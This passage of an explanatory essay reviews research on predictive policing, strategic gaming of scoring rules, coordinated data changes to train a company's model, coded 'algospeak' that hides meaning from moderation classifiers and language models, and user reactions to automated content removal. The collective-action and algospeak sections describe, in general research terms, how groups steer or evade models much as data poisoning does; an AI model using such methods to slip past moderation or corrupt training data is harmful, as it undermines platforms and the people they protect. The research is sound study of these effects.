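People may also withdraw from institutions unrelated to policing. The sociologist Sarah Brayne called this *system avoidance* in *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014). Using two large American surveys of young people, she found that those who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or jailed were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, but no less likely to take part in religious or civic groups.

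This contrast is the best part of the evidence because someone who was merely poor or isolated might avoid churches as well as banks, while someone who feared being traced would mainly avoid places that keep formal records. Still, the surveys can't rule out every other difference between the groups. For example, a criminal record makes it harder to get a job, even for someone who isn't trying to avoid employers.

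If Brayne is right, an agency that adds hospital or school records to its model will get data with systematic gaps, and the missing people will often be those the police already know best.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department piloted a list of 426 people whom a model had rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The paper suggests that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases.

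That is a version of the urn with people instead of districts. Officers look harder at the people on the list and make more arrests among them, and the arrests then make those people look more dangerous to any model that uses arrest records. (Some of them may well have been guilty, and the study doesn't show how the arrests affected later scores.)

Robert McDaniel was on the list. According to Matt Stroud's *Heat Listed*, published by The Verge in 2021, police came to his home in 2013 and told him he was likely to be involved in a shooting, though they could not say whether as the gunman or the victim. He had no record of violence. The visits made people in his neighbourhood suspect that he was an informant. He was later shot twice, and he blames the list for both shootings.

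Nobody can confirm from McDaniel's account alone what the gunmen were thinking. But anyone checking the model's forecasts against events would count the one about him as correct, since he was involved in a shooting. If he is right about the cause, the forecast came true partly because the police acted on it. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

A more accurate list might not have reassured McDaniel. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues that a trustworthy institution must be competent, be designed to respond to the people who depend on it, and give them adequate reason to believe that it meets both conditions. An algorithm that people cannot understand can therefore make the police less trustworthy even if it is fair and more accurate than an officer. The argument is philosophical rather than empirical, but it describes McDaniel's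 position well, since he had no practical way to find out why he was on the list or how to get off it.

### What researchers have measured in working systems

Both the evidence that police conduct affects reporting and Brayne's evidence on avoidance come from policing in general. The urn and Bogotá results come from simulations. Researchers studying place-based systems that police have used have mostly measured crime and arrests.

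The best-known trials took place in Los Angeles, where officers got a map of hot spots from PredPol's algorithm on randomly chosen days and from a police analyst on the others. Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had ties to PredPol, reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport that found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh that found serious violent crime 34% lower in temporary hot spots and 24% lower in chronic ones.

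A follow-up to the Los Angeles trials by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when the algorithm chose where police patrolled and days when analysts did. There were more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but not after adjusting for the amount of crime there. This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than an analyst would have, but not that either was fair, because both worked from police records. The follow-up also provides little evidence about feedback. As Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, it did not examine where police would concentrate after long use. Since the two methods took turns in the same city, any distortion that one put into the records could have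 affected the other.

Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. A system could hardly run away on discoveries like that.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that feedback also affects ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high past crime without forecasting. The predictive system was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the bias led to too many patrols in white neighbourhoods. By contrast, Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) found that PredPol's predictions disproportionately targeted these groups. Who is over-policed evidently depends on the city and on which crimes the system counts.

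Jabri's study comes closest to measuring the loop. In November 2019 the department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept producing the old list in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that were no longer on their maps.

Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per thousand squares per shift, or roughly 30%, and did not seem to move to nearby areas. Traffic incidents probably rose, though the evidence is weaker. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no comparable fall for black people, and there were signs that traffic arrests of black people rose.

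How patrols affect later predictions therefore depends on the crime. If patrols deter burglary, the square looks safer and the software sends officers elsewhere, perhaps too soon. A system that counted traffic offences discovered by patrols would keep sending officers back to the same square. PredPol did not count them in this jurisdiction, which seems wise.

None of these studies measured whether the software itself made residents trust the police less. Most people would have had trouble noticing the software. In Jabri's data, nearly half of the squares that appeared on the original list during a nine-month period were on it for fewer than six day shifts. People do have doubts when someone shows them how such tools work. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), 39 Milwaukee residents tried a crime-mapping tool and questioned its basic purpose, while the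 seven law enforcement participants often accepted the first map they saw.

Jabri's count of calls about gunfire comes closest to measuring cooperation, and it went up in the squares that officers were told to patrol. Residents may have been more willing to call when they could see a patrol car nearby, which would be the opposite of withdrawal. But officers can report gunfire too, and the data do not show who made the calls.

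## How people change their behaviour to avoid being flagged

When people expect a system to score them and change what it records, the data may no longer mean the same thing. The operator still has as much data as before, unlike the police when residents stop reporting crimes. Suppose a bank notices that reliable borrowers tend to hold several credit lines. Once applicants find out, some will open credit lines just to look reliable, and the bank will learn less from counting them.

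People change their behaviour for different reasons. A benefit claimant who hides her earnings from a fraud screen to get money she isn't entitled to is *evading* it. Another claimant has nothing to hide but turns down a week of irregular work in case the change in his income triggers a check, which is *defensive adaptation*. A group of claimants might also *protest* by agreeing to give the same odd answer to a question they find intrusive, hoping the agency will drop it. They want to change the system and not just their own results.

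Researchers often call all of this gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses the word for methods that break no rule but give someone an unintended advantage. In its example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school, so parents fill their attics with unread books. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that wins people outcomes they don't deserve, so avoiding an unjustified refusal doesn't count. If the school would otherwise have wrongly rejected a gifted child, filling the attic with books to get her in is gaming under the first definition but not the second.

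Cofone and Strandburg's definition is more useful here because it separates cheats from honest people protecting themselves. But applying it requires knowing what people deserve, and the Dutch courts took years to decide this for a parent with a missing €190.

### Scores and pass marks

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change what the rule will see. Someone whose original features are x chooses the features x′ that maximise

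f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the benefit of the resulting decision and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. This is *strategic classification*. The institution wants its decisions to match people's original features, so it needs a rule that still works after everyone has responded.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more deserve to pass. Each applicant gains 1 from passing and loses 0.1 for every point they add to their score, so nobody will add more than ten points. If the institution sets the pass mark at 50, everyone who originally scored 40 or more can reach it, and about 100 people who don't deserve to pass will pass.

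The institution can prevent this by raising the mark to 60. Someone at 45 would then have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so she gives up. Everyone from 50 up can still reach the mark without spending more than they gain, so every decision is correct. But an honest person at 55 must now spend 0.5 to keep what she already deserved.

| Pass mark | Undeserving people who pass | Total the undeserving spend | Total the deserving spend |
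|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 55 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Applicants spend 50 in total at each of these marks. Raising the mark doesn't reduce what they waste on improving their scores, but it shifts the spending from undeserving applicants to deserving ones.

The honest people would also look guilty. With the pass mark at 60, nobody has a visible score between 50 and 60, and about 100 people have exactly 60. An analyst who saw that cluster might well suspect cheating, although they all deserved to pass.

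How well an institution can anticipate such responses depends on what they cost the people making them. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for simple kinds of cost, such as the price of extra books, but proved that for costs in general even a good approximation is computationally intractable (unless P = NP). They also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of spammers' costs of changing their messages. It beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was wrong and spammers did only a little gaming. The burden on spammers will worry few people, but most systems that score the public would also burden many honest people.

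### The burden on people who deserved to pass

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the *social burden*:

social burden = the average, over people who deserve a favourable decision, of the least they would have to spend to get it

In the example, the social burden is 0 when the mark is 50 and 0.1 when the mark is 60. Milli and colleagues prove that any rule that serves an institution better than the one it would choose if nobody adapted also imposes a larger social burden. The proof assumes that looking more deserving takes more effort or money and looking less deserving takes none, which seems reasonable for credit scores or exam results.

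They also argue that the most accurate rule is often not the best one. In the example, moving the mark from 50 to 55 removes half the errors and imposes only a quarter of the burden that a mark of 60 would. An aid organisation might choose a mark near 55 after a disaster, because its supplies are limited but the people who most need help may be least able to prove it.

This is the clearest formal example of how locally correct decisions can hurt people. If auditors checked every decision with the mark at 60, they would find no mistakes and would not see what the honest applicants had spent. The model doesn't cover whether those applicants would resent the spending. Most people accept some cost of proving who they are or what they earn, and some of the spending may be useful in itself, as when a borrower improves her score by paying off debt.

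Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among people who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming would therefore add more to the burden on creditworthy black applicants than on creditworthy white ones. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, how hard it is to gain each point, so their results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

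### When adapting costs some people more

Some honest people can adapt more easily than others. An applicant with an accountant, for example, may find it easier than one who has trouble getting online. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies what happens when one group finds it harder than another to change its features. The difficulty can be a matter of money, time, effort or access to information, and the same expense may hurt a poorer person more.

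Suppose each point still costs members of group A 0.1 but costs members of group B 0.2, so members of B can afford only five points. In both groups, everyone at 50 or above deserves to pass.

| Pass mark | Who passes in group A | Who passes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Everyone from 45 up | Everyone from 50 up |
| 60 | Everyone from 50 up | Everyone from 55 up |

At a pass mark of 55, the institution judges group B perfectly but lets in undeserving members of A. Raising the mark to 60 removes the errors in A but makes the institution reject deserving members of B. A mark in between produces some of both errors. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, any rational institution that must use one rule for everyone will err only in favour of the group with lower costs and against the group with higher costs. This can happen even if both groups are equally deserving.

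Subsidising group B's costs can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose the institution has set the mark at 55, because it particularly dislikes rejecting deserving people, and then pays half of B's costs. Both groups now pay 0.1 a point, so the institution can eliminate its remaining errors by raising the mark to 60. A member of B at 55, who used to pass without spending anything, now has to spend 0.5 even with the subsidy. Nobody in either group is better off, and many people are worse off. The institution gains if avoiding the errors is worth more to it than the subsidy costs. Hu and colleagues found cases like this, in which only the institution benefits from the subsidy.

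A benefits agency that offers free help with paperwork shouldn't then demand more paperwork because everyone has help. If it keeps its requirements the same, claimants benefit from the help.

### Whether to keep the rule secret

Many operators would rather keep their decision rules secret. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy a fragile defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

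Secrecy can also lead people to adapt in the wrong way. A nervous claimant who doesn't know what triggers a check may avoid many harmless things. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) show in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* that people who misjudge how much each feature counts will put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people respond to algorithms with such biases, and their model suggests that the biases can help or harm the institution. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also cites recent evidence that people's behaviour differs substantially from the perfectly rational responses that most strategic classification theory assumes.

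Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, found problems with both publishing and hiding the rules that a system uses to treat groups fairly. If the rules are public, members of an advantaged group may exploit them, sometimes so much that the gap between groups becomes wider than it would be with no fairness rule. If the rules are secret, the system accepts fewer qualified people, and members of both groups have to do more to adapt. They propose publishing a list of possible rules without saying which one is in force, so that people can gradually work it out from the system's decisions. In their experiments, this did better than full publication or full secrecy.

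Refusing claims without identifying the rule seems much less attractive when applied to real claimants. Someone who needs money for rent can't go through a series of refusals to learn the rule, and it is hard to challenge a rule that the agency won't identify.

Cofone and Strandburg are suspicious of operators who say they need secrecy to prevent gaming, because secrecy also hides bias and poor work. They propose that operators publish at least their error rates and how their decisions are distributed across groups. The public could learn a lot about a system's quality from these figures, and publishing them wouldn't help anyone cheat. If the figures looked bad, the operator would have to explain them or disclose more. The British MP who questioned the DWP about its models wanted much the same figures.

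### The cost of cheating a rule you accept

So far, the only thing stopping anyone from evading the rule has been the expense. Many people would also feel bad about cheating a system they consider fair. Perceived legitimacy could enter the model as an extra cost:

f(x′) − c(x, x′) − g

where g is the discomfort of evading a rule one accepts. It is zero for people who think the rule has no right to bind them. It is presumably also zero for honest people who are only trying to get what they deserve.

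Suppose g is 0.4 for everyone who doesn't deserve to pass. It is then worth their paying for at most six points instead of ten, so the institution can keep them all out with a pass mark of 56 instead of 60. The honest person at 55 now spends 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the total cost to honest people falls from 50 to 18. If the system then lost its legitimacy and g fell to zero, about 40 undeserving people would pass. The institution would probably respond by raising the mark, which would increase the cost to honest applicants.

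That could start a spiral in which a higher mark burdens honest people more, they and others come to see the rule as unfair, more people feel free to evade it, and the institution raises the mark again. This is plausible, but the models of Milli, Hu and their colleagues don't account for whether people feel bound by a rule, and neither does the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, which examined how people misjudge a classifier's features. It is unclear whether anyone has measured g directly.

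Researchers could try to measure the effect of legitimacy in a laboratory. They could let participants misreport their own scores for money, under a rule the participants had either voted for or had imposed on them, and vary the reward for cheating. If people needed a larger reward before they cheated on a rule they had voted for, the difference would be a rough estimate, in money, of what legitimacy is worth. That would still be far from measuring how a benefit claimant feels about the DWP.

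### When honesty itself depends on the screen

In the models above, people change how deserving they look. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them choose whether to comply in the first place, for example by reporting income truthfully. Each person complies if

cost of complying ≤ r × (T − F)

where r is what a favourable decision is worth, T is the chance that someone who complies gets one, and F is the chance that someone who doesn't comply gets one anyway. The cost can be financial, psychological or social. It is negative for people who would rather comply even without a reward, so a loss of legitimacy could raise it.

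Suppose a screen clears 80% of people who comply and 30% of those who don't, and being cleared is worth 2 to each person. Complying raises the chance of being cleared by 50 percentage points, which is worth 1, so everyone whose cost of complying is at most 1 will comply. If costs in group X are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 84% of X comply. If group Y's costs have the same distribution but a mean of 1, only 50% of Y comply.

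Now suppose the screen clears only 60% of those who comply. Compliance falls to about 73% in X and 34% in Y, even if nobody is angry, because honesty has become less rewarding. False positives can therefore make people less honest without affecting the system's legitimacy. An agency that saw compliance fall after introducing a harsh screen couldn't assume that distrust was the cause.

Penn and Patty use the model to revisit the conflict between fairness measures that Amsterdam faced. With the original screen, both groups have the same error rates, but 93% of favourable decisions in X go to people who complied, compared with only 73% in Y, because fewer people in Y comply. If the agency doubled the value of a favourable decision for members of Y, from 2 to 4, 84% of them would comply, the same share as in X, and both measures would be equal across the groups.

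The agency would then attach different consequences to the same decision depending on a person's group. Penn and Patty show that this is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout, as they are here, but not always when the two groups' costs overlap in a more complicated way. They compare unequal consequences to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income, which many people accept. People might find the idea much harder to accept if the groups were ethnic.

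The result is purely theoretical and applies only to behaviour that people can still change when they learn about the rule. In practice, it means that base rates, which fraud screeners usually regard as facts about a population, may partly depend on how the screen treats people.

### Acting together

One applicant can change her own score, but changing a model trained on thousands of people usually takes a group. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members coordinate changes to their data so that a company's model learns what the group wants it to learn. For instance, freelancers might all add the same inconsequential mark to their CVs so that the model learns to associate it with a particular skill.

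Let α be the group's share of the training data and p the share of everyone else's data that already contains the mark. If members can also change how the training data label their CVs, and the company's model fits its data as well as possible, then

success rate ≥ 1 − p(1 − α)/α

The group succeeds when the model gives its chosen label to a CV with the mark added. If the group supplies 0.5% of the data and the mark appears in one in 100,000 other CVs, the success rate is at least 99.8%. If the mark appears in one in 1,000, the guaranteed rate falls to about 80%. A small group can succeed because it competes only with the few other CVs that contain the mark.

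Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform. When they altered both the text and the labels, fewer than 100 CVs were enough for near-perfect success. When they altered only the text, which is more realistic because workers often can't choose their own labels, they needed a few hundred.

They describe the approach as "decidedly not adversarial" because participants are legitimately pursuing their own interests when these differ from the company's. That fairly describes workers who want a platform to stop overlooking them. But the method closely resembles data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model by tampering with its training data. A fraud ring could coordinate in the same way, so the technique alone doesn't show whether a group is protesting or evading detection.

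The researchers edited the CVs themselves, so everyone in their imaginary group followed the instructions perfectly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with members who made mistakes. In a group that made up 0.5% of the data, about 100 CVs, high levels of error in both the text and the labels cut the success rate from nearly 100% to just under 60%. Errors in the text alone reduced it much less.

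Recruiting more people doesn't necessarily make up for poor coordination. A group in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group twice its size in which 40% did. Organisers may therefore do better to explain the plan clearly to 50 people than to recruit another 50 who half understand it.

Groups can also interfere with each other. Karan and colleagues discuss earlier simulations in which two groups used the same mark to teach a model different things, and both did much worse. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for any number of groups acting on one system. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends it so that each group can calculate a minimum success rate without knowing exactly what the others are doing.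 A group does well if its own data outweigh the conflicting signals from other groups and from everyone else, and groups with compatible aims can strengthen each other. The minimums held for classifiers trained on altered synthetic data and US census data.

Collective action is harder for real groups than for researchers with a dataset. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points out that people can free-ride, sharing in the benefits without taking part. A delivery driver who joins a campaign such as #DeclineNow, in which DoorDash drivers agreed to turn down badly paid orders, gives up income today for higher pay that other drivers will also receive. The 2026 paper by Battiloro and colleagues also cites evidence that *differentially private* training, which protects individuals by limiting how much any one person's record can influence a model, can make collective action less effective.

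None of these experiments measured whether people organise because they consider a system illegitimate. The drivers' campaign was about pay, and a driver could join it while accepting DoorDash's right to assign orders by algorithm.

### Coded language on social media

Coded language is one easily observed way people adapt. Social media users replace words they think will trigger automated moderation with substitutes that other people will understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) note in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that this reverses the usual purpose of a code, because the aim is to hide meaning from machines rather than people.

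The more a writer disguises a message, the less likely a moderation system is to detect it, but readers are also less likely to understand it. This loss of clarity is much like the cost c(x, x′) in the model. Fillies and colleagues tested the trade-off by disguising 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways, each to five degrees, which produced 700 messages. They asked seven language models to identify the misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words.

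As the disguise became heavier, detection fell for almost every combination of model and method, and understanding usually fell too, though less consistently. In the detailed results for one model, the methods that hid misinformation best also tended to be the hardest to decode. This limits large-scale evasion, because someone who wants to reach millions of strangers can't write in a code that only a few of them know.

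The limit is probably looser for people than for the models in this experiment. No human readers took part, and the models saw each message without the shared history that helps members of a community understand one another. Members of a close-knit group, whether a support group or a network of propagandists, can understand messages too heavily disguised for a stranger to follow.

Fillies and colleagues mostly write about malicious users, and all of their test sentences were misinformation. But a woman who wants to describe her own assault might disguise words in the same way, as a defence against a filter that she fears will mistake her post for abuse. Other users might adopt a code to mock a rule they consider absurd, which is closer to protest. In each case, the moderation system receives an altered word.

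The right response to coded language depends on who is using it. If rule-breakers are using it to avoid detection, a platform can reasonably try to detect it. If honest people are using it to avoid the platform's mistakes, the platform should make fewer mistakes or offer an appeal that works. If people are using it in protest, the platform should reconsider the rule or at least defend it openly. Suppose 1,000 posts use a new code word for a drug, 200 of them by dealers and 800 by people talking about their recovery. If the platform adds the word to its filter and removes all the posts, four out of five removals will be wrong, and the people in recovery will have to find another word.

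## How users respond when automated moderation removes their posts

When a platform's drug filter deletes a post about recovery from addiction, the writer can appeal, post less, try again or leave. Platforms log most of these choices, so researchers can sometimes compare what people think of an automated decision with what they do afterwards.

### From a score to a removal

Automated moderation usually starts with a *classifier*, a model that scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform chooses a threshold and decides what to do with posts that score above it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) lists options such as deleting the post, holding it temporarily, putting it behind an age barrier, adding a warning or no longer recommending it. The platform can also send posts that score near the threshold to a human moderator. Jigsaw, the Google sister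 company behind the widely used classifier Perspective, discourages full automation because such models make mistakes.

The user may then get a notice and a chance to appeal. If another model handles the appeal, a human may never see the post.

### Half a million mistakes a day

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted there in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of everything posted, but about one in ten of the items Meta removed.

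Meta made more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 573,000 a day, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. If people posted 200 billion items, about the fewest that "hundreds of billions" could mean, Meta wrongly removed one in 3,800. Someone who posts or comments five times a day would then lose something by mistake about once every two years. But mistakes aren't spread evenly, so some people will lose posts much more often.

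Meta calls the share of its removals that were correct *precision*. To estimate it, reviewers re-examine a sample of removed items and decide whether each one broke Meta's policies (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Precision therefore measures whether individual removals were correct under Meta's own rules. It doesn't measure whether users accept those rules, and it counts pieces of content rather than banned accounts.

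Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts precision in the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. An average can hide short periods with more errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period.

### What followed when Meta automated less

In January 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking and significantly reduced its automated detection and demotion of posts (Blackwell, 2025, *Content Moderation Futures*). The company said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes.

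Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company's moderation mistakes in the United States had halved, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Prevalence, the estimated share of viewed content that breaks the rules, stayed about the same in most areas at first. In the third quarter, it rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how its reviewers label the samples used to estimate prevalence.

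A fall in wrongful removals doesn't necessarily mean that moderation has improved, because a platform can make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 200 of them wrongly. If it raises its threshold for removal and then removes only 200 a day, 20 of them wrongly, it makes 90% fewer mistakes but also removes 620 fewer posts that break the rules. Social Media Today raised this kind of concern about Meta's second-quarter figures because enforcement against bullying had dropped sharply.

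The prevalence figures reduce that concern, because prevalence should have risen if many people were seeing the posts that Meta no longer caught. However, Meta also relaxed some of its rules that January, and a post that no longer breaks a rule doesn't count towards prevalence, even if it upsets many people. None of these figures measures whether users trusted Meta more.

Meta has since turned back towards automation, announcing in March 2026 that more advanced AI would take over more of the work. A spokesman said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026).

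### Why one threshold fails some groups twice

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation classifiers, from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2024 they ran more than five million queries, using four collections of hateful and harmless texts. The classifiers often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". They wrongly flagged posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including posts that used reclaimed slurs or replied to hate speech. The classifiers also missed veiled hatred, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

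Suppose a gay man jokingly uses a slur about himself, and the classifier scores his post at 0.8. A stranger then insinuates, without naming any group, that people like him are a danger to children, and this post scores 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform deletes the joke and leaves the attack. With a threshold of 0.9 it leaves both, and with 0.2 it deletes both. No threshold removes only the attack, because the joke scores higher.

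Researchers can test a classifier by measuring how often it scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% of the time if it guessed. On a collection of mostly veiled hate speech, Google's service scored 49% when half the test texts concerned Jewish people. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 harmless ones.

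Other failures come from a badly chosen threshold. On the same collection, Perspective ranked texts correctly 83% of the time, yet it missed 75% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

These services may have changed since 2024, and large platforms mostly build their own classifiers. Still, the tests show how a platform could both remove a group's posts and fail to protect it from abuse. Its members would have two reasons to distrust the platform, and an appeal would address only the removals. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which the wrongful removal of posts about disability led users to censor themselves or disengage.

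### Fairness and the next violation

Tyler's theory predicts that users who think a removal was fair will break fewer rules afterwards. He and several colleagues first tested this on Facebook, in two studies of people whose posts the platform had taken down. In both, users who rated the procedure as fair were less likely to break the rules again. In the second study, the researchers also sent randomly chosen users a message emphasising the fairness of Facebook's procedures. These users later broke the rules less often than users who received no message.

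Random assignment makes this the best evidence that perceptions of a removal can change behaviour. But the message described Facebook's procedures without improving them, so a platform could presumably get some of the same benefit by praising a poor process.

In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (2022), Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of self-harm. Twitter had made each of them delete the offending tweet before using the site again. The researchers matched the answers to Twitter's records and found that 22% of respondents broke a rule again within 90 days.

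Users who thought the process was fair were slightly less likely to reoffend (standardised beta = −0.05). Someone whose fairness rating was one standard deviation above average would have had about a 20% chance of reoffending instead of 22%. Past violations were more than twice as strongly linked to reoffending, and the whole model explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending.

Small effects can matter on a large platform. About 236,000 users met the survey's criteria. Roughly 5,000 fewer of them would have reoffended if Twitter could have raised all their fairness ratings by one standard deviation and if the link were causal. But a full standard deviation is a big improvement, and the survey can show only a correlation. The survey also missed the people who had withdrawn most completely, because users who had already left Twitter never saw the invitation. Only 5.6% of those who saw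 it responded.

The respondents' reasons for posting suggest that many of them needed information more than persuasion. About a third said they thought the tweet was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone. A quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure whether it did, although Twitter had notified all of them of a violation within the previous month.

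Of the seven aspects of treatment in the survey, respect correlated most strongly with overall fairness. This is surprising, because nobody from Twitter had spoken to these users. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that the lack of direct communication may itself have felt disrespectful.

### Whether users keep reporting

Platforms also need users to report abuse. Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler (2025) studied this on Nextdoor, a social network where neighbours use their real names. *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of teaching notes on their paper, describes surveys of 2,536 users who had reported a post and 1,004 who had had one removed. People who thought moderation was fair reported more posts over the next three months and visited the site slightly more often.

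Of the users who had a post removed, 64% had also reported someone else's. A platform that treats these users as troublemakers may therefore lose some of the people who report posts.

On Nextdoor, unlike on Twitter and Facebook, users' fairness ratings did not significantly predict whether the platform would remove another of their posts. This may be because volunteer neighbours make the decisions on Nextdoor. But the difference may not be real, because the Nextdoor estimate (−0.032) was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Twitter's (−0.05).

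About a third of the people in the removal survey did not remember losing a post, so some of them were rating the fairness of a removal they had forgotten or never noticed. The results also may not apply to automated systems, because volunteers decide what to remove.

### When a bot removes the post

People tend to rate an algorithm's decision as less fair than the same decision by a human, as Mok and colleagues found with loan assessments. Reddit users' behaviour suggests the opposite. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared 11.8 million removals made between 2021 and 2025 by bots, individual moderators and shared accounts that moderators use as a team.

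A user counted as probably self-censoring if their posting fell more steeply than it does for 95% of Reddit users in an ordinary month. A user counted as compliant if they neither withdrew in this way nor kept losing posts at an unusually high rate. On average, users were 7 percentage points less likely to self-censor and 4.5 points more likely to comply after removal by a bot than after removal by an individual moderator. Compared with removal by a team account, they were 8.5 points less likely to self-censor and 7.8 points more likely to comply.

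Zhou and colleagues suggest that removal by a bot feels like the impersonal application of a rule, so users don't take it as a judgement of them. This is plausible, but the bots also had easier cases. About 55% of their removals were for account issues, such as an account being too new or having too little *karma*, the points users earn from one another. Account issues made up 15% of individual moderators' removals and 18% of team accounts'. A newcomer who can't post yet can wait and earn some points.

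The advantage of bots appeared in every category of violation and was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes. That answers part of the objection. But bots probably catch the clearest violations in each category and leave the arguable ones to people, who then make the decisions that users most resent. The researchers also identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in usernames, which must have misclassified some accounts.

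The study can't show that replacing moderators with bots would make users more compliant, but it is evidence against the idea that people will stop posting just because a machine made the decision. The results are also weak evidence of approval, since someone can think a karma requirement is silly and still meet it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that removal messages with reasoned explanations were associated with fewer repeat violations when the problem was formatting, which users can easily fix. For harmful content, longer messages were associated with more repeat violations. Most users had no further removals, so these differences need cautious interpretation, but platforms shouldn't assume that longer notices are better.

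### Appeals that change little

In Martin and Waldman's survey, a right of appeal made unfavourable decisions seem considerably more legitimate. But in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against moderation decisions in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

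Vaccaro and colleagues also examined the appeals that people wrote. Many disputed the decision itself, while others objected to the system's inconsistency, the use of automation or the whole aim of moderating content. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post cannot resolve those broader complaints.

Recent account bans show how little an appeal can achieve. In March 2026 Meta accused Camille Hanson, who teaches English with her husband to nearly a million followers, of breaking its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, told her it would permanently delete her information and said she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans better and have humans review appeals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to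 appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Meta's spokesman replied that its older AI tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about.

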